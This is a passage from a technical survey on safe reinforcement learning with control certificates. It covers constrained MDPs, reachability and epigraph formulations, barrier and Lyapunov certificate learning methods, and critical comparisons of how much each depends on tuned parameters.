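Counterexample-guided training, the usual way to repair policies and certificates, requires a model of the system. Yu and colleagues repair them without a model. They run the system, or a simulator whose equations they don't know, and collect the states where something goes wrong.

The basic monitor flags a state if it is unsafe or violates one of the certificate's conditions. Without the dynamics, the monitor can't compute how fast B changes, so it estimates the rate from two successive measurements. The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to the time between the measurements. A second monitor estimates the time until a violation and flags the state if that time is too short. The algorithm then retrains both networks on the flagged states and repeats the process until the monitor flags no more.

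Monitoring the certificate gives an earlier and more useful signal than waiting for a crash. If the braking cart coasts towards the wall at 6 m/s, B becomes positive 9 metres from the wall, 1.5 seconds before the collision. The crash is already unavoidable during those 1.5 seconds, so the mistake happened earlier, and the certificate helps locate it. A certificate is even more necessary for monitoring stability, because no finite recording can show that a system will never converge.

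Yu and colleagues used this method to make existing learned policies safer on two control tasks. But the loop ends when the monitor stops finding violations, which proves nothing about states it hasn't visited. They accept that no method can guarantee correctness at every state without further assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

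## Constraints and certificates inside reinforcement learning

Most of the certificate methods described so far need equations for the dynamics, and they stop once the inequalities hold, even if the resulting policy is slow. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these equations and optimizes performance, but its safety depends on reward weights. Several research groups have tried to combine the two approaches. The simplest combination keeps the reward for performance and replaces the safety penalty with a limit.

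### From a penalty to a limit

A constrained Markov decision process has one or more cost functions besides its reward. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return J_R among those whose expected cost J_C is at most a limit d. Most algorithms do this through a combined objective called the Lagrangian:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight, but the algorithm sets it. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ itself:

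λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

In the earlier two-route example, the fast route takes 10 steps with a 2% crash risk and the safe route takes 20 steps with no crash risk. Suppose the designer limits the crash rate to 0.5%, λ starts at 410 and is updated with a step size of 4,000, and the policy adapts fully after each update. The first update raises λ to 410 + 4,000 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 470.

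| λ | Expected loss, fast route | Expected loss, safe route | Route chosen | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 18.2 | 20 | Fast | 470 |
| 470 | 19.4 | 20 | Fast | 530 |
| 530 | 20.6 | 20 | Safe | 510 |
| 510 | 20.2 | 20 | Safe | 490 |
| 490 | 19.8 | 20 | Fast | 550 |

After that, the multiplier cycles through 550, 530, 510 and 490. These values are close to the threshold of 500, which the designer could calculate only by knowing the crash risk in advance.

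The policy takes the fast route in one round out of four, so its crash rate averages exactly 0.5% across rounds. The best policy under this limit randomly chooses the fast route on a quarter of trips. As in the earlier example with a 10% risk, no fixed penalty makes such a mixture the only optimal policy. But the policy from any single round always takes the same route, so an engineer who deploys the last one may get the version that crashes on 2% of trips.

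The algorithm also has to estimate the crash rate from experience. If it measures 100 trips on the fast route, there is a 13% chance that none crashes, in which case λ falls when it should rise.

### Direct Behavior Specification

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) tested penalties and limits on the same task. They worked on video game characters, for which a designer often has several requirements at once. In their main environment, a character has to reach a goal tile. It should also look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

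They first tried penalties. They tested seven penalty weights for each requirement, between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one policy for 3 million steps with each combination of weights.

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and did the task well |
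| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

Looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking to a goal, so almost any weight works. Avoiding lava interferes more, because lava is often in the way. The two successful combinations of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, so neither weight had a single good value. A finer grid might have found a solution for three requirements, but it would have needed even more runs.

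In the constrained version, each cost is 1 on steps where the unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then how often the behaviour occurs, so the designer can directly set a limit such as "at most 1% of steps in lava". With other kinds of cost, it can be hard to know what limit is reasonable. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study that had to train an unconstrained policy first to see what costs were typical.

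Plain multipliers failed when the researchers imposed an impossible requirement, never touching the ground. The requirement's multiplier grew without limit and training collapsed. They fixed this by scaling the multipliers and the reward weight so that their sum is always 1. But with five requirements, the multipliers left too little weight on the main reward, and the character learned to satisfy every requirement without ever reaching the goal, like the beginner who stands still in the two-route example.

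To solve this, they also required the character to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. While its success rate is below that, the multiplier for this requirement also raises the weight on the main reward. With this addition, the policies met all five requirements and did the task, on average over five runs of 10 million steps each. The method also worked with four requirements in a much larger environment, where training took up to 50 million steps.

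The comparison with penalties is uneven because each constrained policy trained for more than three times as long as each penalty policy, and the penalty version had no equivalent of the success requirement. Still, the 343 penalty runs used about a billion steps in total, compared with 50 million for the five constrained runs.

The limits are easy to interpret, but the algorithm that enforces them has its own parameters. In the smaller environment, the multipliers had a learning rate of 0.03 and changed every 2,000 steps. In the larger one, the learning rate was 0.00005 and they changed at every step. The required success rate also fell from 99% to 80%.

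### Average cost and single trajectories

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over many trajectories. In the two-route example, a policy with a crash rate of 0.5% satisfies the limit even if it crashes every time from one starting position in 200 and never from the others. Similarly, a character that spends one episode in a hundred entirely in lava and avoids it in the rest meets a 1% limit on time in lava.

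In theory, a limit of zero removes this problem, because costs can't be negative and their average is zero only if violations have probability zero. In practice, the algorithm sees a finite number of trajectories, and the multiplier stops growing once a batch contains no violations. In AutoCost, He and colleagues found that two standard algorithms kept producing violations under a limit of zero.

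A barrier function imposes a condition at each state instead. A good result at one state can't make up for a violation at another.

### Tracking the worst violation

Another way to avoid averages is to change what the value function adds up. Let h(x) measure how far a state is inside the unsafe set, with negative numbers for safe states. The reachability value V(x) is the largest h that the system will encounter from x onwards under the safest possible policy. It satisfies

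V(x) = max(h(x), min over u of V(x_next))

The safety value function V(x) is the larger of the current violation and the worst one still to come, whereas an ordinary value function adds the current reward to the discounted value of the next state. Taking the maximum means that a thousand safe steps can't cancel one collision. If V(x) ≤ 0, some policy keeps the system safe forever.

For the cart braking towards a wall, h is minus the distance to the wall. Under full braking, the cart's closest approach is d − v²/(2a), so V = v²/(2a) − d, which is the barrier function worked out by hand earlier.

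Control engineers traditionally compute such values on a grid using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which becomes impractical with more than a few state variables. Reinforcement learning can instead approximate the values from experience. With either method, the value describes only the safest policy, which would have the cart brake all the time.

The epigraph form brings performance back. Let J be the total cost of a trajectory, such as its duration, and let z be a budget for that cost. For each budget, the algorithm looks for the policy that minimizes

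max(worst h along the trajectory, J − z)

If the minimum is zero or less, some policy is both safe and within budget. An outer search then finds the smallest budget for which this is true. Suppose a robot can take three routes past an obstacle. The last three columns of the table give the value of the expression above for three budgets.

| Route | Duration | Worst h | z = 12 | z = 14 | z = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
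| Fast | 10 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 14 s | −0.2 m | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Slow | 20 s | −1 m | 8 | 6 | 4 |

A budget of 12 seconds is too small because every entry is positive. The smallest workable budget is 14 seconds, which gives the middle route, the fastest safe one.

A weighted sum J + wh selects the middle route only if w is between about 5.7 and 7.5. Penalizing only overlap with the obstacle works for any w above 8, but that threshold depends on the routes. The epigraph form has no weight. It compares metres with seconds, but changing the units of either can't change whether the larger of the two values is positive.

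So and Fan (2023) combined the epigraph form with reinforcement learning in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The policy network needs the remaining budget as an extra input, because the acceptable risk of delay depends on how much time is left. The designer therefore has to choose the range of budgets for training. Because the networks only approximate the values, a result slightly below zero doesn't prove safety.

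### Learning a safety index and a policy together

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, use multipliers to train a policy and a certificate without knowing the dynamics. Their certificate is a safety index φ, which plays the same role as B, with the same sign convention. If φ is positive, it must fall by at least a set amount at the next step. Otherwise, it must stay at or below zero.

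The index has a form chosen by hand:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kd'

Here d is the distance to an obstacle, d_min is the smallest safe distance and d' is the rate at which d changes. Training adjusts σ, n and k.

The braking cart shows why k matters. With σ and d_min at zero and n = 1, the index is φ = kv − d. A k of 1 is too low, because it counts a cart moving at 6 m/s as safe 6 metres from the wall, although the cart needs 9 metres to stop. For speeds up to 6 m/s, full braking can keep φ from rising above zero only if k is at least 3. The index then requires 18 metres at 6 m/s, twice the stopping distance, because kv is linear in speed and can't follow the curve v²/4.

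A single multiplier would again enforce the condition only on average, so Ma and colleagues use a network that gives each state its own multiplier. If some action satisfies the condition at a state, the multiplier there settles at a finite value. If no action does, it grows to a preset cap, which indicates that the index is wrong at that state. Training then adjusts σ, n and k to reduce the violation. It updates the policy fastest, the multipliers more slowly and the index slowest. Ma and colleagues prove that this process converges under certain assumptions about smoothness and learning rates, but only to a local optimum.

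The researchers tested the method, FAC-SIS, in six environments from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. After training, it was the only method with no violations. Three standard constrained algorithms had violations in every environment, even with a cost limit of zero. An index based on distance alone did worst, since it ignores speed, and a hand-tuned index with a speed term failed when the obstacles were larger. FAC-SIS earned about as much reward as the others when the robot had to push a box, but somewhat less when it only had to reach a goal.

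The evidence that the index is a valid certificate comes from samples. In a small collision-avoidance problem, the states where no action satisfied the condition overlapped slightly with the states the robot visited. The researchers also computed the true safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi analysis. In the slices they plotted, the learned safe set lay inside the true one, whereas the hand-tuned index had included some states from which a collision was unavoidable.

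### Learning without violations during training

FAC-SIS still crashes while it learns. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on an expensive robot. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, tried to eliminate violations during training as well. Their method, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns little reward, and repeats four steps:

1. Collect data without leaving the certified safe set.
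2. Train five neural networks to predict the next state.
3. Train a barrier function for the current policy.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it certified.

Two of the three barrier conditions hold by construction. In the sign convention used here, the barrier function is

B(x) = softplus(g(x) − g(x₀)) + U(x) − 1

where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), g is a neural network and x₀ is the starting state. U is close to 0 on ordinary safe states and above 1 on unsafe ones. At the start, B is about 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, so the starting state is safe whatever g has learned. On unsafe states, B is always positive. Training only has to ensure that the policy never leaves the set where B ≤ 0, according to all five prediction networks. It does this by searching for the worst violations with 10,000 moving test states.

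To explore, CRABS samples 100 random variations on the policy's action and picks one that the networks predict will keep the system in the certified set. If there isn't one, it uses the certified policy's own action. As the predictions improve, the set grows and CRABS can explore further.

Luo and Ma tested this on four tasks with a pendulum or a cart-pole. In three of them, the highest rewards lie close to the safety limit. In one, for example, the goal is to swing a pole as far as possible without letting it reach horizontal. CRABS had no violations in any of its 16 runs, while the other methods typically had hundreds, and at least 80 even on the two-state pendulum. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than CRABS on two of the tasks.

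These tasks give another example of a penalty that works poorly. The researchers tried penalties of 3, 10, 30 and 100 points per violation for the ordinary algorithm and chose 30. With a penalty of 100, the algorithm still committed about 167 violations, and its total reward could stay below 2 after a million steps.

The count of zero violations excludes the training that produced CRABS's starting policy. The researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning for 100,000 steps, checked the policy every 10,000 steps and kept the first safe one. This training had no protection against violations and probably caused some. The ordinary algorithm received the same kind of head start, so the comparison is still fair. On a real machine, however, someone would have to obtain the first safe policy another way.

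As Luo and Ma acknowledge, CRABS doesn't offer a formal guarantee either. The five networks could all be wrong in the same direction, and the search could miss a violation. CRABS is also slow for such small systems. A run took about 12 hours on three of the tasks and 60 on the fourth. Luo and Ma expect larger systems to be harder mainly because accurate predictions would need much more data.

### Value functions as barrier functions

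Massiani and colleagues showed that an optimal value function can serve as a barrier function if the failure penalty is large enough. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) makes this practical with a reward that doesn't require choosing a penalty. The system earns 1 point for each safe step, and the episode ends when the system enters an unsafe state.

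With a discount factor γ, a state from which the system can stay safe forever has value V = 1/(1 − γ). A state from which failure can be delayed for at most H steps has value at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, these values are 100 and about 9.6. Any threshold R between them separates the two kinds of state, so B = R − V is a barrier function.

A learned value function can be inexact and still have a suitable threshold, provided its error is everywhere below γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)), half the gap between the two groups. That limit is about 45 points out of 100 in this example, which Tan and colleagues call very permissive, but it shrinks quickly as H grows. If a vehicle can be doomed for 5 seconds before it crashes, H is 50 at 10 steps per second, and the permitted error is about 30 points. At 100 steps per second, H is 500 and the permitted error is 0.33 points. The discount factor therefore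 has to suit the control frequency, as it does with an ordinary crash penalty.

The main experiment used a cart-pole. A standard network learned to balance the pole for an average of 493 out of a possible 500 steps, yet its value function satisfied the barrier conditions at only 48% of sampled states. The researchers then used the value function as a safety filter, which replaces a random action with the network's highest-ranked action whenever the random one looks unsafe. With this filter, the pole stayed up for about nine steps. The value function was good enough to choose actions along the trajectories the policy normally follows, but not to detect danger elsewhere.

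Three changes helped: limiting the network's output to the possible range of values, training it directly on unsafe states, and starting episodes from more varied positions. The best version satisfied the conditions at nearly all sampled states, but some filtered episodes still ended in failure. Sampling gives only statistical evidence that the conditions hold. The system also has to fail many times to learn to recognize failure, unless recordings of failures already exist. The researchers used existing recordings for three simulated walking robots, and data from random behaviour worked best for two of the robots.

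Du, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, also turn a value function into a certificate, but theirs covers reaching the goal as well as safety. The cost at each step is the distance to the goal, and an unsafe state costs a constant C per step from then on. The cost C has to satisfy

C > c_max(1 − γᴺ)/γᴺ

where c_max is the largest ordinary cost per step and N is the length of an episode. At γ = 0.99, C must be more than 1.7 times c_max for 100-step episodes and 151 times for 500-step episodes. The penalty is back, but the designer can calculate it from known quantities.

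In a simulated quadrotor task, the method had fewer violations during training than three other reinforcement learning methods. Du and colleagues also flew the policy on a small real quadrotor. But the certificate labelled some unsafe corners of the obstacles as safe.

The four methods differ most in what they need before training starts.

| Method | Needed before training | Evidence for the certificate | Main settings left to a person |
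|---|---|---|---|
| FAC-SIS (Ma and colleagues) | Form of the index; measurements of distance and speed | Sampled states; comparison with the true safe set on a small problem | Required rate of decrease, multiplier cap, three learning speeds |
| CRABS (Luo and Ma) | A safe policy, plus 500 safe trajectories for two tasks | No violations in 16 runs | Shape of U, number of prediction networks, search settings, weight on growing the safe set |
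| Value function as barrier (Tan and colleagues) | A limit on how long failure can be delayed | Sampled states | Discount factor, threshold R, starting positions |
| Lyapunov barrier critic (Du and colleagues) | Goal position and labels for unsafe states | Plots and test flights | Cost C, safety threshold, required rate of decrease |

### Verifying a policy that began with reinforcement learning

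None of these four methods proves that its certificate is valid. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) prove theirs in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, but they again need the equations of the dynamics. Their test case is a 12 kg spacecraft that must dock with another. The model has two position and two velocity variables, and thrust is limited to 1 newton in each direction. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s at the target and rises slightly with distance.

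Reinforcement learning alone gave erratic results. The researchers trained policies of several sizes with PPO and simulated each on 4,000 trajectories.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Trajectories within the speed limit | Trajectories that docked |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% |

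Nearly every network learned to dock, but safety didn't improve steadily with size. Even the 100% results are only simulations. The researchers chose a network with two layers of 20 neurons, small enough to verify, and trained it together with a certificate V that must satisfy three conditions:

- V ≤ 1 at every starting state
- V ≥ 1.00001 at every unsafe state
- wherever V ≤ 1 outside the goal, V falls by at least 0.0000001 at the next step

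Together, these conditions guarantee that a spacecraft starting with V ≤ 1 stays safe and eventually reaches the goal, but the proof doesn't give a useful bound on how long that takes. At the minimum rate, V would take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0, while the simulated policies usually docked in about 50 steps.

The counterexample-guided training, which uses an exact verifier called Marabou, changes the policy as well as the certificate, so the verified policy is not the one that reinforcement learning produced. PPO supplies a starting point, as the linear controller does in other certificate methods.

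To get that starting point, Mandal and colleagues changed how the reward measures distance, rescaled it for shorter approaches and added a term to discourage spiral trajectories. They made some of these changes because the original policy's behaviour was hard to verify. A certificate can show that the final policy is safe even if the reward was poor, but a poor reward may still give certificate training a bad starting point.

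With a 12-hour limit per attempt, the basic method verified a policy in only one of five attempts when the spacecraft started within 1 metre of the target along each axis, and in none at 2 metres or more. In a modified version, V was set by hand on the goal and the unsafe set, so the network had to learn it only in between. All five attempts then succeeded at both 1 and 2 metres, two succeeded at 3 metres, and none succeeded at 4 or 5.

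To cover greater starting distances, they divided the task into stages. The first policy brings the spacecraft to the target from up to 3 metres away. The second starts from up to 5 metres and only has to reach the region that the first certificate covers. A simple rule switches from one policy to the next. With five such policies, they verified docking from rest at any position within 11 metres along each axis.

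The full sequence took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five parallel attempts at each stage. It covers a small part of the original benchmark, in which the spacecraft starts 150 metres away. The designer has to choose the stages, and the paper leaves a general method for choosing them to future work. Other settings include the three thresholds in the conditions, two training margins and two loss weights. The decrease condition is weighted ten times as heavily as the starting condition because it is harder to satisfy.

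### Certificates as a test of trained policies

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, use a certificate to compare trained policies rather than to train new ones. They consider families of similar tasks, such as driving a car around an obstacle to a goal that moves a little further with each task. A network learns the certificate from successful demonstrations on the first few tasks. The certificate's value must fall steadily along each demonstration and be negative at every unsafe state. They then run each policy on new tasks and count the states where these conditions fail.

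Policies with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every step after a policy enters an unsafe state counts as a violation. The violation count also identifies the states where a policy stops making progress, which a success rate can't do, and this may be the more useful result. The count doesn't prove anything about the policy, because the certificate comes from demonstrations and the test covers only the trajectories that the researchers ran.

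## Measured dependence on tuned parameters

Researchers who develop certificate methods often say these methods need less tuning than reinforcement learning. Testing this requires changing each method's parameters and measuring how much the resulting policies change. Most studies instead choose one setting of the parameters for each method and report which method scores higher.

### What a fair comparison needs

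A fair comparison needs a shared task metric, because a policy tends to do well on whatever it was trained to satisfy, whether a reward or a certificate's inequalities. Both methods should also have the same knowledge of the system. If only one has the equations of motion, its advantage may come from the equations.

Tuning effort should be equal too. Because of reward overfitting, each method needs its own search with the same number of training runs.

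Comparable parameter ranges are harder to choose because a collision penalty and a certificate's margin have no common unit. Almost any method also looks sensitive if the range includes absurd values. Fixing the ranges before seeing any results helps, but choosing them still takes judgement.

Which method is better can also depend on how many settings the engineer can try. Suppose method A scores 7 with every setting, while method B scores 9 with one setting in five and −5 with the others. B averages −2.2, so A is much better for someone who trains once. The best B policy from five random settings scores 4.4 on average, and the best from nine scores 7.1, slightly more than A. A curve of the best score against the number of settings tried would show this, but none of the studies below reports one.

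Each experiment in the earlier sections covers only part of the question. Lee and Kong and Hao varied reward weights but did not compare the results with a certificate method. Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied the bounds on their certificate network but did not train a policy on a reward. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same policy network, but only the certificate method had the equations.

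### Plain costs on four simple tasks

Layeghi, Tonneau and Mistry (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov and Optimal Control*, asked whether reinforcement learning can solve simple control tasks without the adjustments that usually help it. Some of those adjustments are in the benchmark rather than the reward. A standard cart-pole benchmark ends an episode once the pole tilts by 0.2 radians, so the policy never has to handle large angles. A standard robot-arm benchmark has so much friction that the dynamics become nearly linear. They removed the early termination, the heavy friction and the limits on the control input, and used plain quadratic costs.

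Their own method learns a function V and computes the policy from it, so there is no separate policy network. For dynamics x' = f(x) + g(x)u and a control cost uᵀRu, the policy is

u = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V(x)

If V is the optimal value function, here the lowest total cost from each state, it falls along a trajectory exactly as fast as cost builds up. One version of the method penalizes any difference between the two rates. The other penalizes only the case where V falls more slowly than cost builds up, which makes V a kind of Lyapunov function.

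For example, suppose the system is x' = u and the cost is x² + u². With V = x², the policy is u = −x. V then falls at a rate of 2x², which equals the cost, so V is optimal. With V = 2x², the policy is u = −2x. V falls at a rate of 8x², which exceeds the cost of 5x², so the second version accepts it. The system still converges, but the total cost is 25% above the minimum. Both versions reject V = ½x², which falls at a rate of 0.5x² while the cost is 1.25x².

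Layeghi and colleagues compared this method with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the negative of the cost as the reward. They report how many times higher the costs of PPO and SAC were, but some of these factors don't match the costs printed beside them, so the last two columns give recomputed factors.

| Task | Cost, new method | Cost, PPO | Cost, SAC | PPO factor | SAC factor |
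|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 2,086 | 15,514 | 3,831,268 | 7.4 | 1,836 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 3,569 | 33,147 | 255,855 | 9.3 | 72 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 3,869 | 93,109 | 2,360,775 | 24 | 610 |
| Double integrator | 179 | 360 | 13,312 | 2.0 | 74 |

For the swing-up task, the paper reports that the new method beats PPO by a factor of 144 and SAC by a factor of 10,379, but the costs give 9.3 and 72. Dividing SAC's cost by 24.65, which is the new method's remaining constraint error rather than its cost, gives the 10,379. The headline claim of beating SAC by four orders of magnitude and PPO by two seems to rest on these two reported factors. The largest recomputed factors are 1,836 for SAC and 24 for PPO. The paper also understates the factor for SAC on the balancing task, reporting 284 where the costs give 610.

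The new method still has the lowest cost on every task, but the comparison is far from equal. The method uses exact, differentiable equations of motion, both in training V and in the formula for its policy. Unlike the PPO and SAC policies, its policy also takes time as an input, which matters in a task with a fixed end. Layeghi and colleagues attribute much of the difference in cost to these features.

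The comparison also stops when the new method has converged, which is early for PPO. Convergence took about 30,000 time steps for balancing and up to 250,000 for the swing-up. All three algorithms used the same horizon, which was chosen by searching over several values for the new method. Layeghi and colleagues say they tuned the learning settings of PPO and SAC as well as they could, but they don't say how much effort this took.

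The SAC results look especially suspicious for the double integrator, a mass that the policy pushes along a line. With a quadratic cost and no input limits, the LQR formula gives a good policy directly. A cost 74 times higher suggests that something in the set-up suited SAC badly. One possible cause is the scale of the reward. Layeghi and colleagues cite an earlier reproducibility study in which rescaling alone made some policies fail completely.

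The new method doesn't remove the weights either. Its quadratic costs use different matrices for different tasks. In the swing-up, the cost penalizes the state only at the end, with weights of 80, 600, 0.8 and 4.5 on the four state variables, so the largest weight is 750 times the smallest. For balancing, the weights are 0, 25, 0.5 and 0.1 throughout. Layeghi and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen cost can lead to poor performance, but they don't report results for other weights. The experiment therefore shows that PPO and SAC did badly with these costs, but it doesn't show that the new method depends less on the weights.

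The learned V also proves little about safety or stability. The Lyapunov version satisfied its stability condition for 90 of 100 starting states on the double integrator and 85 of 100 on the balancing task. A quadratic Lyapunov function from the LQR formula would cover every starting state on the double integrator.

### When one method starts with a working controller

One method in a comparison can also know more than the others because it learns from demonstrations. In *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) learned a Lyapunov function from the recorded behaviour of an existing planner, then used it in a new planner that looks only one step ahead. They compared this planner with PPO, SAC and MBPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model. They ran each algorithm with two ways of handling the state limits, either ending the episode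 at a violation or subtracting a penalty from the reward.

| Controller | Pendulum stabilised | Car reaches goal | Car reaches goal within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, early ending | 14.7% | 15.2% | 0.5% |
| PPO, penalty | 26.3% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| SAC, early ending | 30.0% | 12.3% | 0% |
| SAC, penalty | 27.2% | 8.0% | 0% |
| MBPO, early ending | 12.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| MBPO, penalty | 26.0% | 6.0% | 0% |
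| Planner that supplied the demonstrations | 36.0% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Planner with learned Lyapunov function | 35.3% | 86.0% | 72.7% |

The motor is too weak to save the pendulum from many of its starting positions, so 36% is the best any controller could do. On the car, the learned planner performs far better than reinforcement learning but only about as well as the planner that supplied its examples, so most of its advantage was available before training began. The learned planner needed only 20,000 recorded transitions, compared with 4 million for PPO and SAC.

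Penalizing violations instead of ending the episode early nearly doubled PPO's success on the pendulum but nearly halved it on the car.

The Lyapunov method has its own parameters, including α, the weight of the Lyapunov function in the planner's objective. In theory, a larger α enlarges the region from which the system converges, but a very large α can stop the planner's solver from converging. After failing to tune the planner by gradient descent, Mittal and colleagues searched a grid of values for α.

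### Barrier values as a reward

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, ran the most direct sensitivity test of this group. Small automated vehicles enter a simulated four-way intersection, each with its own route, and all learn with the same version of PPO. The reward has one term for progress along the route and one for safety. Only the safety term differs between three versions:

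- The distance version penalizes a vehicle for being too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road.
- The time-to-collision version replaces the distance between vehicles with the time until they would collide at constant velocity.
- The barrier version penalizes actions that violate a barrier condition.

The barrier version uses hand-written functions based on the distances between vehicles and from vehicles to the road edges. At each step, it uses a model of the vehicles to compute how far their chosen actions violate the barrier condition. The penalty grows in proportion to the violation and reaches its maximum of 1 at a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a violation of 0.05 gives a penalty of 0.5.

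The barrier condition gives more immediate feedback than a distance penalty does. In the braking-cart example, the distance penalty at 10 metres from the wall is the same whether the cart moves at 1 m/s or 6 m/s, and whether it brakes or accelerates. The barrier condition takes the cart's speed and acceleration into account.

The shared task metric covers 60 seconds of driving. It adds 1 for each vehicle that reaches its exit, subtracts 1 for each collision and subtracts a small penalty for harsh acceleration.

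| Safety term | Safety parameters varied | Settings tested | Mean score | Standard deviation across settings | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 1 | 9 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Time to collision | 2 | 20 | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Distance | 2 | 24 | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

An engineer who picked one of the tested settings at random would do far better with the barrier version. Trying every setting and keeping the best would give a score of 8.5 after 9 training runs with the barrier version, compared with 7.7 after 20 runs with the time-to-collision version. The barrier version therefore mainly reduces the effort of finding a good setting. The paper reports only one score per setting, so the 0.8 gap between the best scores could be due to chance.

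The difference in sensitivity is hard to interpret because the parameters were varied over ranges of different widths. The barrier threshold varied by a factor of 5, from 0.04 to 0.20. The distance thresholds varied by factors of about 7 for the road and 15 for other vehicles, and the time threshold by a factor of 3. A wider range for the barrier threshold might have included bad values too. All three best scores occurred with at least one parameter at the end of its range, so better settings may lie outside the ranges.

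The barrier version also has more than one safety parameter, counting those that stayed fixed. The designer has to choose the barrier functions and how quickly the condition lets a vehicle approach the boundary, which κ set in the earlier examples. Unlike the distance version, the barrier version also requires a vehicle model during training.

The weight of 0.1 on progress, one of the fixed parameters, brings back the original trade-off between safety and speed. A vehicle moving at full speed along its route earns up to 0.1 points per step. The safety term averages the penalties over all other vehicles and then divides by three, so with five vehicles, the largest possible penalty for endangering one other vehicle is 1/4 ÷ 3, or about 0.083 points per step. That is less than the vehicle can earn by driving at full speed, and the penalty shrinks as more vehicles are added. The two other versions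 use the same average, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but it shows that low sensitivity to the threshold doesn't imply low sensitivity to the reward as a whole.

The task metric also allows a lot of risk. Before the comfort penalty, nine exits with no collisions score the same as 19 exits with ten collisions. By the risk-tolerance check of Knox and colleagues, driving scores higher than staying parked whenever exits outnumber collisions.

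As a second measure, Xu and Alrifaee computed how much a safety filter would have to correct each policy's actions. For the best policy of each version, the correction was 1.3% with the barrier condition, 1.9% with time to collision and 10.0% with distance. The filter enforces the same condition that the barrier version trains on, so the measure favours that version. A value above zero also means that the policy still violates the condition at times, and nothing in the method proves that the trained policy is safe.

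### Exploring without a model

Zhang and Fan (2023), in *Learning to Stabilize High-dimensional Unknown Systems Using Lyapunov-guided Exploration*, come closer to giving both sides the same knowledge. Their method, LYGE, doesn't have the equations of motion. It starts with a policy that imitates imperfect demonstrations, then repeats three steps:

1. Learn a model of the system near the states visited so far.
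2. Train a Lyapunov function V and a policy on those states, without letting the policy change too much.
3. Run the new policy to collect more data, which should lie closer to the goal.

PPO started from the same imitation policy. Its reward fell with distance from the goal, so PPO also had information about the goal. The table gives each policy's score on PPO's reward, averaged over five training runs.

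| System | Score, LYGE | Score, PPO | Training samples, LYGE | Training samples, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,987 | 1,933 | 160,000 | 2 million |
| Cart-pole | 939 | 936 | 160,000 | 500,000 |
| Cart with double pole | 8,700 | 9,194 | 480,000 | 5 million |
| Drone landing near the ground | 9,608 | 8,058 | 240,000 | 5 million |
| F-16 pulling out of a dive | 798 | 466 | 480,000 | 2 million |
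| F-16 flying to a waypoint | 340 | −29 | 560,000 | 10 million |

With simple rewards such as 1 minus the distance from the goal state, PPO does about as well as LYGE on the first two systems and better on the third. PPO's poor result on the cart-pole in Layeghi and colleagues' test is therefore probably due largely to the cost function, the short training or the lack of a good starting policy. LYGE does clearly better on the drone and the F-16, which has 16 state variables, although its waypoint results vary widely between runs.

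PPO and LYGE differed more in tuning effort than in knowledge. PPO's rewards were simple formulas. The drone's reward, for instance, was 10 minus the length of the state error, which counted a metre of position error the same as 1 m/s of speed. LYGE had three loss weights, which Zhang and Fan chose separately for each system.

| System | Weight on V = 0 at the goal | Weight on V falling | Weight on small policy changes |
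|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Cart-pole | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Cart with double pole | 100,000 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Drone | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| F-16, dive | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| F-16, waypoint | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |

Their general advice is to restrict policy changes lightly on simple systems and heavily on complex ones. The cart-pole is an exception. It is a simple system, but its control inputs are such small numbers that a change in them needs a large weight to matter. The right reward weights also depend on the units used.

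Zhang and Fan also varied three parameters on the cart-pole, where the maximum score is about 1,000. One is the margin ε. Another is λ, which sets how fast V has to fall. At every recorded state, the loss asks for

V(x_next) ≤ λV(x) − ε

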